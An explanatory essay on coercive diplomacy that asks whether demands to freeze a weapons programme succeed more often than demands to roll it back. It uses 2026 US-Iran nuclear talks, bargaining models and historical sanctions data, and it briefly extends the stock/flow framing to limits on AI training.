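# Freeze demands and rollback demands in coercive bargaining

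## What separates a demand to stop from a demand to undo?

In coercive bargaining, one state, the coercer, makes a demand of another, the target, and threatens to punish refusal. When the dispute is over a weapons or technology programme, the coercer can demand a freeze, in which the target keeps what it has but makes no further progress, or a rollback, in which the target gives up, destroys or reverses progress it has already made. Coercers often make both demands at once. The two differ in kind as well as in severity, which is part of why a target may accept one and refuse the other.

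The United States made both kinds of demand in talks with Iran in Islamabad in April 2026, during a ceasefire in the war that had begun with US and Israeli strikes on February 28. According to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026), the United States asked Iran to accept a 20-year moratorium on enriching uranium (a freeze) and to send all its highly enriched uranium out of the country (a rollback). Iran proposed a moratorium lasting a "single digit" number of years and offered to dilute the uranium at home under monitoring. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*, reports that Iran offered five years and that the uranium in dispute was 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent.

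Iran haggled over the length of the moratorium, but it refused to send the uranium abroad and proposed a different step. A foreign ministry spokesman said the material would not leave "under any circumstances". RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's top security official repeated this position on November 11. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) still listed the stockpile among the sticking points that month, along with international inspectors' lack of access.

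Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90. Down-blending lowers the share by mixing highly enriched uranium with a weaker grade. A state with working centrifuges can enrich the mixture again, but it has to repeat work it had already done. Plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, forms inside a reactor's fuel, and a chemical step called reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel.

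### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated threats by who has to move first. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an opponent from starting something. The coercer lays a minefield or announces a line, for example, and then waits. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make the opponent do something, and the coercer usually has to start the action and keep it going until the opponent responds. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road can simply wait, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

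Unlike a deterrent threat, a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off compliance forever. It also raises the question of extent, since, in Schelling's words, "'Stop where you are' is simple; 'Go back' leads to 'How far?'" A state deterred from crossing a line can say it never meant to cross it, but giving in to a compellent threat is harder to disguise. The Soviet Union, for example, could not claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway.

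A rollback demand is compellence on every one of these points. Iran would have had to publicly load some quantity of uranium into containers by some date. The humiliation of doing so gives the target another reason to refuse, which can be a drawback for a coercer that mainly wants the uranium gone. Some coercers still want compliance to be humiliating or visible. Schelling thought President Kennedy wanted visible compliance over Cuba, and Davenport quotes President Trump as unwilling to let Iran "feel like they have a win".

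A freeze demand is harder to classify. Formally it is a request for inaction, like a deterrent demand, but the programme is already running, so the target state has to act to stop it. Schelling wrote that deterring an opponent from continuing what he is already doing "has some of the character of a compellent threat", above all in its timing and in who must take the initiative. The coercer again needs a deadline, and may have to start punishing the target before it complies. The question of "how far?" does not have to arise if the activity is discrete enough to be prohibited entirely, as in a ban on all enrichment. It does arise for a freeze at the present level, because the two sides first have to agree on what that level is.

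In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Todd Sechser (2011) classifies a demand as compellent if the target must change the material status quo to comply, and deterrent if the target can comply by doing nothing. He used this distinction to sort 210 historical cases. He left out China's 1950 warning to the United States against crossing into North Korea because US troops had not yet crossed, although Washington had already approved the advance.

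Under Sechser's test, the same freeze demand can change category as the programme changes. In the spring of 2025 Iran was enriching uranium, so a moratorium would have meant shutting down centrifuges. Israeli and US strikes that June wrecked its main facilities. A year later Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding. Its ninth paragraph, which appears in Fox News' *Trump signs Iran memorandum of understanding as expert weighs in on risks*, commits Iran to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until a final deal, while the United States adds no sanctions and no forces in the region. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* notes that the programme had shown little activity since the strikes. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the commitment an easy promise to make with so much of the material under rubble. By Sechser's test this freeze is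 nearly pure deterrence, so Iran's acceptance is weak evidence that a state will halt a programme running at full speed.

The clause also shows what happens when nobody sets a baseline, the recorded state of a programme against which others can judge a freeze. Darya Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, finds the phrasing odd. An explicit moratorium on enrichment, or a promise not to rebuild what the strikes had damaged, would have reassured her more. The quoted wording leaves open whether digging out a buried container of uranium would change the status quo.

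### Stopping short, undoing, changing the government

Alexander George, a political scientist who thought Schelling's term covered too much, sorted demands by how much the coercer wants. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, which he edited with William Simons (second edition, 1994), he defined coercive diplomacy as an effort to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action already under way. Deterrence falls outside the definition because the opponent has not yet acted. So does blackmail, where the coercer uses threats to take something of value from a victim. Within it George distinguished three kinds of demand, in rising order of ambition:

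- that the opponent stop short of the goal;
- that the opponent undo the action;
- that the opponent change its government.

A freeze is a demand that an opponent stop short of its goal, and a rollback is a demand that it undo what it has already done. George regarded a third kind, the demand to replace a government, as the outer limit of coercive bargaining, since a threat with that aim is hard to describe as defensive.

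The two schemes differ slightly on freezes. Schelling treats a freeze as a mixture of deterrence and compellence, while George places it wholly within coercive diplomacy, as the kind of demand closest to deterrence. This difference matters less than the reasoning behind George's ranking, which is that the more the coercer demands, the more strongly the target wants to resist. The choice of demand is therefore as much a strategic decision as the choice of threat.

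The size of a demand also affects the coercer's own resolve, which complicates any simple preference for small demands. George argues that a coercer does best when it asks for something that matters more to itself than to the target. If it asks for things beyond its own important interests, the balance of motivation shifts in the target's favor. But a rollback demand may address what the coercer fears most. Washington, for example, had more reason to worry about 440 kilograms of nearly weapons-grade uranium than about centrifuges that were no longer spinning. In such a case, the larger demand increases both sides' resolve, and George's logic alone is not enough to determine whose increases more.

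Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, uses prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, to explain why it is harder to make a target undo an action than stop one. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and take bigger gambles to avoid losses. A target told to stop forgoes a gain, but one told to undo what it has done faces a loss and may take serious risks to avoid it.

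Levy adds an equally important exception. A state that has recently lost ground often keeps its earlier position as its reference point, so even stopping feels like accepting a loss. After the 2025 strikes, Iran's reference point could plausibly be the programme it had before the bombing. A 20-year moratorium would then make the damage close to permanent. This reading is an inference, but it fits Iran's willingness to freeze its programme during negotiations and its resistance to freezing it for two decades.

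The coercer and the target may also disagree about which situation counts as the starting point. Sechser recounts Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein's argument that when the United States threatened China over Taiwan in the 1950s, Washington saw itself as defending the status quo, while Beijing saw an attempt to force it to accept an unnatural division of its country. A similar disagreement arises whenever a programme has grown in breach of an agreement, because the coercer measures from the agreement and calls its demand a restoration, while the target measures from what it now holds.

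### What the target holds and what it is adding

A programme's progress has two parts, and it helps to write them down. Let S be the stock, meaning what the target already holds when the demand arrives, and f the flow, meaning what it adds each month. If nothing changes, after t months the target holds

S + f × t.

A freeze sets the flow (f) to zero without changing the existing stock (S), while a rollback reduces the stock. In Islamabad, the stock was the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the flow would have been any further enrichment.

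A freeze is therefore worth most early on, while S is small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, counts about 42 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium as enough for one bomb if enriched further. By that measure, Iran has enough for roughly ten bombs, and it would still have enough for roughly ten after a perfectly observed 20-year moratorium on enrichment. The moratorium would still reduce the danger somewhat, because it would stop Iran from enriching the stock from 60 per cent to 90 per cent, the standard weapons grade. But if the moratorium broke down, nearly all the enrichment work would already be done.

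A rollback without a freeze does not last, because the target refills its stock (S) as long as production (f) stays above zero. A coercer that wants material gone will therefore normally want production stopped as well. This is the most likely reason the United States made both demands together.

S also combines material, machines, buildings and know-how, which differ greatly in how reversible they are. The target can ship out its uranium and scrap its machines, but as The Jerusalem Post points out, bombing a programme does not erase what its scientists know. No rollback demand can remove that knowledge, so even a complete rollback leaves the target able to rebuild faster than it first built.

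### From cap to removal

Real demands come in more than two sizes. Ranked roughly by how much they take from the target, they form a ladder:

1. A cap lets the programme continue under a ceiling. In 2005 Iran proposed limiting itself to 164 centrifuges, a single cascade, and the United States rejected the idea. Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* counts 125 installed cascades by May 2025.
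2. A pause stops an activity for a set time and leaves the equipment intact. Iran's five-year offer in Islamabad was a pause, as was the 20-year American proposal.
3. Disablement makes a facility unusable for a time without destroying it. In 2007 and 2008 North Korean technicians, with American experts present, took out equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear complex so that restarting it would take months. In 2009 North Korea resumed reprocessing there.
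4. Dismantlement takes a facility apart for good. Talks in the weeks before the June 2026 memorandum covered the dismantling of key Iranian nuclear sites, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), alongside enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile and snap inspections.
5. Removal puts the product itself out of the target's reach, as in the American demand that Iran's highly enriched uranium leave the country.

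A demand to pause is a freeze demand, and a demand to dismantle or remove something is a rollback demand. Disablement falls in between, since the target loses the use of something it still owns. A cap can be either, depending on how much the target already has. A limit of one centrifuge cascade was close to a freeze in 2005, when Iran's programme had barely begun. Twenty years later, the same limit would have required Iran to give up 124 of its 125 cascades.

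Down-blending on site is a rollback because it reduces the stock, but the diluted material stays in the country and the target can enrich it again later. That makes it a natural compromise between a coercer that wants the material removed and a target that refuses. The June 2026 memorandum took this approach. Under the terms in Fox News' *Details revealed about the US-Iran memorandum of understanding*, Iran did not immediately have to dismantle anything, surrender its stockpile or end enrichment. The two sides would negotiate what to do with the stockpile, with down-blending under IAEA supervision as the minimum.

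Coercers sometimes change how much they demand. In April 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff seemed to call for a cap when he said Iran had no need to enrich uranium past 3.67 per cent, the ceiling in the 2015 nuclear deal. On April 15 his office posted that Iran must "stop and eliminate" its enrichment programme. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line on Iran, called the later statement a possible clarification. Iran could as easily have seen it as a new and much larger demand.

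### The same terms applied to AI

The stock and flow distinction also applies to artificial intelligence. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, often on many thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The result is the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Computing power is the capacity to do these calculations. Regulators use the total number of calculations in a run as a rough measure of how capable the model may be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

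Finished weights and chips are therefore stock, and the next training run is flow. A freeze demand would be to start no further run above some size, and a rollback demand would be to delete existing weights. No international agreement limiting AI training is in force, so no state has yet faced either demand under one. Any view of how such bargaining would go has to rest on the nuclear cases and on technical facts about AI.

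### Threat, compliance and reward

"Will the demand work?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

A threat is credible to the extent that the target believes the coercer will carry it out if the target refuses. Whether the target complies depends on this credibility, on how much the threatened punishment would hurt, and on how much the target would lose by giving in. A demand's compliance threshold is the lowest level of credibility at which the target expects to lose less by giving in than by refusing, and it is higher for demands that require the target to give up more. The target must also believe that the coercer will reward compliance, at the very least by holding back the punishment. Schelling insisted that a threat is only half of an offer. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target also believes that stopping will keep him safe.

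In 2026 Iran refused to send its uranium abroad, even though it had little reason to think American threats were empty. The United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and gone to war with it in February 2026. Doubt about the threats is therefore a poor explanation for the refusal. The remaining explanations are that Iran thought it would be giving up too much, that it doubted it would get the reward, or both. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained after Islamabad of "maximalism, shifting goalposts, and blockade". The complaint is partly propaganda, but it is also consistent with Iran expecting the pressure to continue whatever it conceded.

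Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that scholars and officials have neglected the coercer's promise of restraint if the target complies. His central idea is the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable also make that promise less believable. On this view, a blockade announced in the middle of negotiations proves the coercer's resolve but also suggests to the target that the punishment will come even if it complies.

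Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may have other demands outstanding. Another state with its own grievances may strike anyway, and for Iran that state is Israel. The concession may also reveal things the coercer did not know and invite further threats.

Uncertainty about reward is a bigger problem for a target told to roll back than for one told to freeze. Schelling's target, told to move back a mile, has to wonder whether it will next be told to move back another. A target that has only stopped still holds its stock and can start again if the coercer breaks its word. Both demands carry the danger of revealing too much. To ship its uranium out, a target must show how much it has, and a verifiable freeze requires it to declare its stock and let inspectors count it to set a baseline.

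## Is a freeze easier to accept, easier to enforce, or both?

A freeze is easier for a target to accept than a rollback that includes the same freeze, because the target gives up less. Whether it is also easier for the coercer to enforce depends mainly on how likely punishment is to change the target's mind, which is much harder to judge. A small model with arbitrary numbers illustrates how the two questions connect.

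### Two conditions

The target decides first. Let p be the credibility of the threat, P the harm the punishment would do, and C the cost of complying. The target gives in if

p × P > C.

The compliance threshold is therefore C divided by P.

The coercer faces its own decision if the target refuses. Punishing costs it K, in money, lives, or trouble with allies. Let q be the chance that punishment brings the target round, V what compliance would then be worth to the coercer, and R what it gains in reputation by keeping its word. The coercer carries out the threat if

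q × V + R ≥ K.

Suppose the target has already gained 40 from its programme and would gain another 20 by continuing. It would lose 80 if the coercer carried out the threatened punishment. Under a freeze, the target forgoes the 20 and loses 5 in face. Under a rollback that also ends further work, it gives up the 40 as well and loses 15 in face, because the surrender is more public. For the coercer, K is 25 and R is 10. The coercer values a freeze at 50 and a rollback at 60, but punishment has a 0.4 chance of producing a freeze and only a 0.1 chance of producing a rollback.

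| | Freeze | Rollback and freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Target's cost of complying | 20 + 5 = 25 | 40 + 20 + 15 = 75 |
| Credibility needed | 25/80 = 0.31 | 75/80 = 0.94 |
| Coercer's return from punishing refusal | 0.4 × 50 + 10 = 30 | 0.1 × 60 + 10 = 16 |
| Coercer's cost of punishing | 25 | 25 |

With these numbers, the target would accept the freeze even if it thought the coercer was probably bluffing, but would accept the rollback only if it was almost sure the coercer was not bluffing. The coercer gains by punishing a refusal to freeze but loses by punishing a refusal to roll back.

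The conditions are linked because a target that understands the coercer's position will doubt any punishment that would leave the coercer worse off. If the target does not know K and thinks every value from 0 to 50 is equally likely, it expects punishment with probability 30/50, or 0.6, for refusing the freeze and 16/50, or 0.32, for refusing the rollback. The same coercer with the same weapons therefore gets the freeze, because 0.6 is well above its threshold of 0.31, but not the rollback, because 0.32 is far below its threshold of 0.94.

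A freeze is easier to accept as long as the target values what it already has, because giving that up and stopping must cost more than stopping alone. The result about enforcement is much less robust. V is higher for the rollback, so if punishment were equally likely to produce either outcome, the coercer would gain more by carrying out the rollback threat. It would punish a refusal to roll back if q were at least 0.25, but a refusal to freeze only if q were at least 0.3. A coercer with more reputation at stake (an R of 19 or higher) would punish both refusals even at the original odds. The claim that freeze threats are more believable therefore depends largely on punishment being much better at stopping a programme than at reversing it.

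That claim is plausible, since a target under pressure has less to give up by stopping. But it depends on the coercer being able to continue or repeat the punishment, because pain that is already over gives the target no reason to concede. The model also leaves out brute force. Bombing can destroy part of a programme whether or not the target agrees to anything, as the strikes on Iran did in June 2025. The value of that destruction belongs on the left side of the coercer's condition and does not depend on q, so it makes punishing a refusal to roll back more attractive than the table suggests.

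### Why undoing costs more

Loss aversion may account for part of the value of 40 that the target places on its existing gain. If the target weighs a loss twice as heavily as a forgone gain of the same size, a stock worth 20 counts as 40 once someone demands it back. Leaders may be less loss-averse than other people. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites research in which political elites were less inclined than the general public to take risks to avoid losses. Without loss aversion, the target would lose 55 by accepting the rollback, and the rollback's threshold would be 0.69, still more than twice the freeze's.

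The loss of face is 5 for a freeze and 15 for a rollback because a rollback is harder to disguise. But a freeze that the target can easily pass off as routine may also be easy to fake, which is a problem for the coercer. Inspections solve that problem but make the concession more visible.

A target that dismantles its machines must also rebuild them if the deal collapses. Even the speed of a reversal can matter, as it did in the ultimatum before the ground war in Kuwait in February 1991. The book chapter *The Scope of Demands* recounts that Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of the country in 21. The United States insisted on two days and seven, which would have forced the Iraqi army to leave equipment behind. Under heavy bombardment, Iraq agreed to withdraw but rejected the timetable because it was unwilling to lose much of its army's equipment.

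The base numbers do not account for the fear that one concession will lead to another demand. At Munich in 1938, Hitler promised the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that he would not forcibly dismantle Czechoslovakia. The political scientist Zagare notes that Hitler absorbed what remained of the country less than six months later. By then Czechoslovakia had given up the border region that held its main fortifications, so it was less able to resist.

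### How much should a coercer demand?

The discussion so far has treated the size of the demand as fixed. Sechser (2018), in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, asks how much a coercer should demand when it does not know how much the target would give up to avoid war. His opening example is Stalin's pressure on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators tried to find the Finns' limit by pointing at a map and asking which islands they might part with. He passed up several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers and invaded on November 30. Finland eventually ceded more territory than he had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

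In Sechser's model, the coercer demands a share, x, of a disputed good that the target already holds and that is worth 1. If the target accepts, it keeps 1 − x. If it refuses, they fight, and the winner takes everything. Let w be the coercer's chance of winning and t the target's cost of fighting. The target can expect 1 − w − t from a war, so it will accept any demand up to w + t. A coercer that knows t demands exactly that much, so a militarily stronger coercer demands more, and the target always accepts.

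Coercion can fail once the coercer is unsure whether it faces a tough target, for which war is fairly cheap, or a weak one, for which war is expensive. Only two demands then make sense. One is the most that a tough target would accept, which is safe because a weak target would accept it too. The other is the most that a weak target would accept, which a tough target would refuse. The coercer should gamble on the larger demand if the chance of facing a tough target is lower than

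(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) ÷ (coercer's cost + weak target's cost).

For example, a coercer might have a 0.4 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.2, while war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3. The safe demand is then 0.5 and the risky one 0.7, and the coercer should make the risky demand if the chance that the target is tough is below 0.4. A stronger coercer might have a 0.5 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, and war with it would cost the tough target 0.15 and the weak one 0.45. The safe demand rises to 0.65 and the risky one to 0.95, and the coercer should now make the risky demand if the chance that the target is tough is below about 0.55. If the target is equally likely to be tough or weak, the weaker coercer makes the safe demand and succeeds, while the stronger one makes the risky demand and has an even chance of war.

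Sechser draws two conclusions from this, both contrary to most writing on coercion. More powerful coercers may fail more often, because their power makes bigger gambles worthwhile. Targets with a reputation for resolve may give in more often, because coercers ask them for less.

If a freeze is safer to demand than a rollback, coercers will tend to demand rollbacks from targets they think are weak and freezes from targets they think are tough. Comparing the success rates of the two demands would then understate the freeze's advantage, because coercers would have demanded freezes in the harder cases.

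Sechser then adds the possibility of a second crisis. A weak target that refuses a large demand now can pass for a tough one and face a smaller demand later, so it will reject some demands that it would accept if it expected no second crisis. In the first set of numbers, suppose that the second dispute, discounted for the chance that it never happens, is worth half as much as the first. The most a weak target will accept then falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The safe demand stays at 0.5. Tough and weak targets both accept it, so a state can yield to a small demand without looking weak. Sechser's earlier article *Goliath's Curse* similarly recommends that coercers use smaller demands or side payments to offset the harm that yielding does to a target's reputation.

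This supports the low figure for loss of face under a freeze, but it does not show how likely the second crisis is. After a freeze, the coercer can still demand the stock, so the target has good reason to expect more pressure, whereas a complete rollback at least removes the object of the dispute. But after a freeze the target would enter the second crisis with its stock intact, an advantage that Sechser's model omits because it keeps the balance of power the same in both rounds.

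The model also does not allow the target to make a counteroffer, as Iran did when it proposed five years in place of 20. In the model, refusal automatically leads to war, so the coercer's threat is always credible. Sechser's results therefore bear on whether a target will accept a demand, but they do not settle whether a coercer would fight over it.

### Will compliance bring relief?

The basic model counts only the risk of punishment for refusing. Adding the risk of punishment despite compliance changes the results a good deal. Let a be the chance that the coercer punishes anyway. Complying now costs C plus a × P, so the target gives in only if

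(p − a) × P > C.

For the freeze to work, p must exceed a by at least 0.31, and for the rollback, by at least 0.94. If the target sees a one-in-ten chance of being hit even if it complies, the freeze needs a credibility of 0.41, which a serious coercer can manage. The rollback needs 1.04, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

The assurance dilemma described by Pauly can make a more frightening threat less effective. Suppose a military build-up raises the target's estimate of the chance of attack if it refuses (p) from 0.6 to 0.8. The build-up also makes the target suspect that an attack is coming whatever it does, so its estimate of the chance of attack if it complies (a) rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The gap between p and a shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives the target less reason to comply.

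Pauly goes further and argues that coercion fails more often for lack of assurance than for lack of credible threats. In the introduction to his book, *When Do Threats Work?*, he says that in his four nuclear cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), concessions most closely followed increases in how credible the target found the assurances. In recordings from the 1990s, Saddam Hussein tells his advisers that Iraq can "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If the sanctions would stay either way, there was little point in putting up with the inspectors. In 2003, the invasion of Iraq made American threats against Libya much more believable, and Muammar Qaddafi responded by seeking assurances. He gave up his weapons programmes after Washington and London had sidelined officials who might wreck a deal and shown him how much they already knew.

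Assurance broke down with Japan in 1941. According to Pauly's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Japanese negotiators offered significant concessions in late August, after the American oil embargo had begun. President Roosevelt answered on September 3 with two more conditions. When Japan was again close to accepting terms in November, he added ten more. Japan's leaders decided that the embargo would continue whatever they gave up. Pauly does not think this fully explains the attack on Pearl Harbor, but it helps explain why a state willing to concede stopped trying.

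In a March 2018 experiment, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The scenarios varied in whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or demanded more afterwards. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise of restraint less so. A record of keeping bargains made the promise more believable. Respondents were most willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the promise. The experiment supports the reasoning behind the term a, but it does not show how large a is in a real crisis, because the participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake and all faced the same kind of demand.

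Pauly's claim that assurance matters more than credibility is harder to establish in general. The United States was the main coercer in his cases, and a target facing a far stronger state may have little doubt about its threats, so changes in assurance can affect the outcome more. Against a coercer of roughly equal strength, doubt about the threat could easily matter more. Iran is also a partial counterexample. In 2003 it scaled back its work on a weapon under severe military threat and without any attempt to reassure it, though it moved some of the work to places where the work was easier to deny. Pauly also finds some support for a rival explanation, that coercion fails because coercers ask for too much.

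Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), give assurance a narrower role. They argue that threats are useful in most disputes because they help a state get a more favourable deal from among those both sides prefer to war. Assurances are necessary only where war would otherwise follow, either because neither side values a compromise enough or because power is shifting between them. If so, assurance should matter more for a rollback than for a freeze. A state that dismantles a weapons programme becomes weaker relative to the coercer and then has to trust it, while a state that freezes keeps roughly the strength it had.

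Libya shows how serious the risk of disarming can be. Eight years after Qaddafi gave up his weapons programmes, American and British air power helped to overthrow him. A freeze would not have required him to take that risk. In May 2018, after the US national security adviser John Bolton spoke of a "Libya model" for North Korea, North Korean state media said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force".

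The same reasoning counts against demanding a freeze and a rollback together under a single threat. If the coercer will punish the target unless it meets both demands, the target gains nothing by freezing alone, and a becomes as large as p. Pauly proposes separating the demands and attaching a different punishment to each, so that a target that meets only one avoids part of the punishment. But this leaves less punishment to back each demand. If the coercer attaches 50 of its 80 units of punishment to the freeze, the freeze's threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.5. The remaining 30 are too few to compel the rollback, because the target would still lose 50 by rolling back after a freeze (its existing gain of 40 and another 10 in face). In this example, the coercer can demand a freeze with some confidence of getting it, but will probably get nothing if it insists on both.

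The type of punishment matters too. Pauly points out that sanctions are usually already in force during negotiations, so the coercer has to promise to lift them, which may require a legislature's help. With military force, the coercer often only has to promise not to use it. He suggests giving sanctions time limits so that they lapse unless renewed.

### A halt has no end date

A target can finish complying with a rollback demand, for example by shipping its uranium abroad or demolishing its reactor. It must comply with a freeze indefinitely, and the coercer has to keep giving it a reason to do so. This weakens both the claim that freezes are easier to accept and the claim that they are easier to enforce.

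The target loses more the longer a freeze lasts. Suppose the programme would bring in a gain of 4 a year. A five-year freeze then means losing 20 in gains and 5 in face, the same total of 25 as before. A ten-year freeze means losing 45 and requires a credibility of 0.56. A 20-year freeze means losing 85, which is more than the punishment, so the target would refuse even if punishment were certain. These figures ignore that governments usually care less about the distant future, and the longest freeze a target would accept depends on how patient it is. Still, they show how Iran could offer a five-year moratorium and resist a 20-year one without contradicting itself. A freeze is a small demand only if it is fairly short or the target expects to gain little by continuing.

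The coercer's difficulty is staying willing to punish violations. Governments change and other crises come up, and the target can wait for a year when the coercer is not ready to enforce the freeze. If the coercer had a 90 per cent chance of being ready in any given year, independent of the other years, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of being ready in all of ten years.

The target can also resume its work a little at a time. In the model, punishing a target that refuses to freeze at all returns 30. Stopping a small breach might be worth only 5 to the coercer, so punishing it would return 0.4 × 5 + 10, or 12, well below the cost of 25. The coercer would not punish the breach unless its own reputation were worth at least 23. A series of such breaches could restart the programme even if none were worth punishing on its own. Smaller punishments for smaller breaches would help, because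 they lower K, but the coercer has to prepare them in advance and persuade its partners to go along.

A freeze has no end date, and neither does the ban on rebuilding that must accompany a rollback. But after a rollback, the target must first replace what it gave up, which makes a breach easier to notice and gives the coercer longer to respond. A freeze is easier to enforce when the threat is made, but it can therefore be harder to enforce five years later.

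### Does asking for less look weak?

A target may take a modest demand as a sign that the coercer lacks the will for a larger one. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013) uses a bargaining model to work out when that inference is sound. A state that insists on everything gives up a good chance of getting part of it peacefully, which makes sense only if the difference between part and everything is worth fighting over. So a high demand can reveal resolve even when making it carries no penalty in itself.

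The 1991 ultimatum over Kuwait fits this pattern. Iraq had already offered to leave on a slower timetable, which the United States could have accepted. By rejecting it, the United States showed that it cared enough about weakening the Iraqi army to fight for a faster withdrawal.

The inference requires two conditions. Both sides must share in the benefits of avoiding war, which rules out a pure take-it-or-leave-it offer like the one in Sechser's model. A higher demand must also be less likely to succeed, even if the target believes the threat behind it. Both conditions are common in disputes over weapons programmes, so a coercer that asks only for a freeze will often reveal something about how far it is prepared to go.

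Trager also explains why states make modest demands anyway. If the target is unlikely to concede everything, a coercer that insists on everything will probably get nothing, so it is reasonable to accept looking weak for a better chance of getting something. If the target seems likely to concede everything, even irresolute coercers will ask for everything. A coercer that asks for less then does not look weak, because the target can infer that it would fight for at least that much. The objection therefore applies most strongly where a freeze is most useful, against a target that would refuse a rollback.

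How much a modest demand hurts the coercer depends on how far the threat's credibility exceeds the level at which the target gives in. In the basic model, the target put the credibility of the freeze threat at 0.6 and needed only 0.31 to give in, so a modest demand could reduce the coercer's credibility by nearly half and still succeed. The harm may be greater later, if the coercer comes back and demands the existing stock as well. The target will then be harder to convince, because it has seen the coercer settle for a freeze and learned that the coercer would rather live with the stock than fight over it.

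## Have demands to stop succeeded more often than demands to undo?

No major dataset on coercion separates demands to stop from demands to undo. Researchers usually sort threats and sanctions by subject or by how ambitious the goal was, so both kinds of demand end up in the same categories. One list of 37 cases gives the wording of every demand, which allows a rough comparison. Targets there complied somewhat more often when the coercer told them only to stop, but none of those successes lasted.

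### What the overall success rates measure

Success rates for coercion depend heavily on what researchers count. In *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly cites estimates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent for American threats. One source of confusion is that most cases in the two standard databases of international crises involve no coercive threat. *Standoffs*, a chapter by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, cites an analysis that found none in about 85 per cent of cases in one database and nearly 90 per cent in the other. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a coercive success, although the coalition had to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait by force.

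Sechser avoided both problems by collecting only explicit demands backed by a threat of force, and by recording voluntary compliance separately from what the coercer later took by fighting. In his 210 cases from 1918 to 2001, the target complied in full 87 times, or 41.4 per cent. He classified 123 cases as involving territory, 99 policy, 23 leadership and 15 reparations, with some overlap. These categories don't distinguish a freeze from a rollback, because a demand to halt a weapons programme and a demand to dismantle it would both count as policy.

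Sechser compares his cases with deterrence, the purest form of telling a state not to proceed. Two earlier studies found that deterrent threats on behalf of allies and other third parties worked 59 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with a 41.4 per cent success rate in his own cases. He calls the comparison tentative because different situations prompt the two kinds of threat. Some of the states counted as deterred may also never have planned to attack. Even if the gap is real, it is weak evidence about demands to freeze a programme that is already running.

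Sanctions research is more relevant to the question because it measures the size of the demand. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, which gave 204 observations because some had several targets, goals or phases. It scores each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the coercer got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. By that fairly generous standard, 34 per cent succeeded.

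| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% |
| Impairing military potential | 9 of 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% |

Optimists about sanctions cite the 34 per cent figure as higher than sceptics had claimed, while sceptics question the method behind it, according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000). The difference between modest and ambitious goals is more useful here than the overall rate, and it has persisted. In Hufbauer's update in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, which covers 224 episodes up to 2014, modest goals still succeed about half the time.

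Many of the modest demands were demands to undo something, such as releasing a prisoner or settling a claim over seized property, so this is not clear support for freezes, even though a freeze is a smaller demand. In 1994, for example, Greece blocked European Union aid to Albania and got shorter prison sentences for ethnic Greek leaders, a case that earned the maximum score of 16. Small reversals can therefore succeed quite often. The size of the concession seems to matter both when the target is told to stop and when it is told to undo something.

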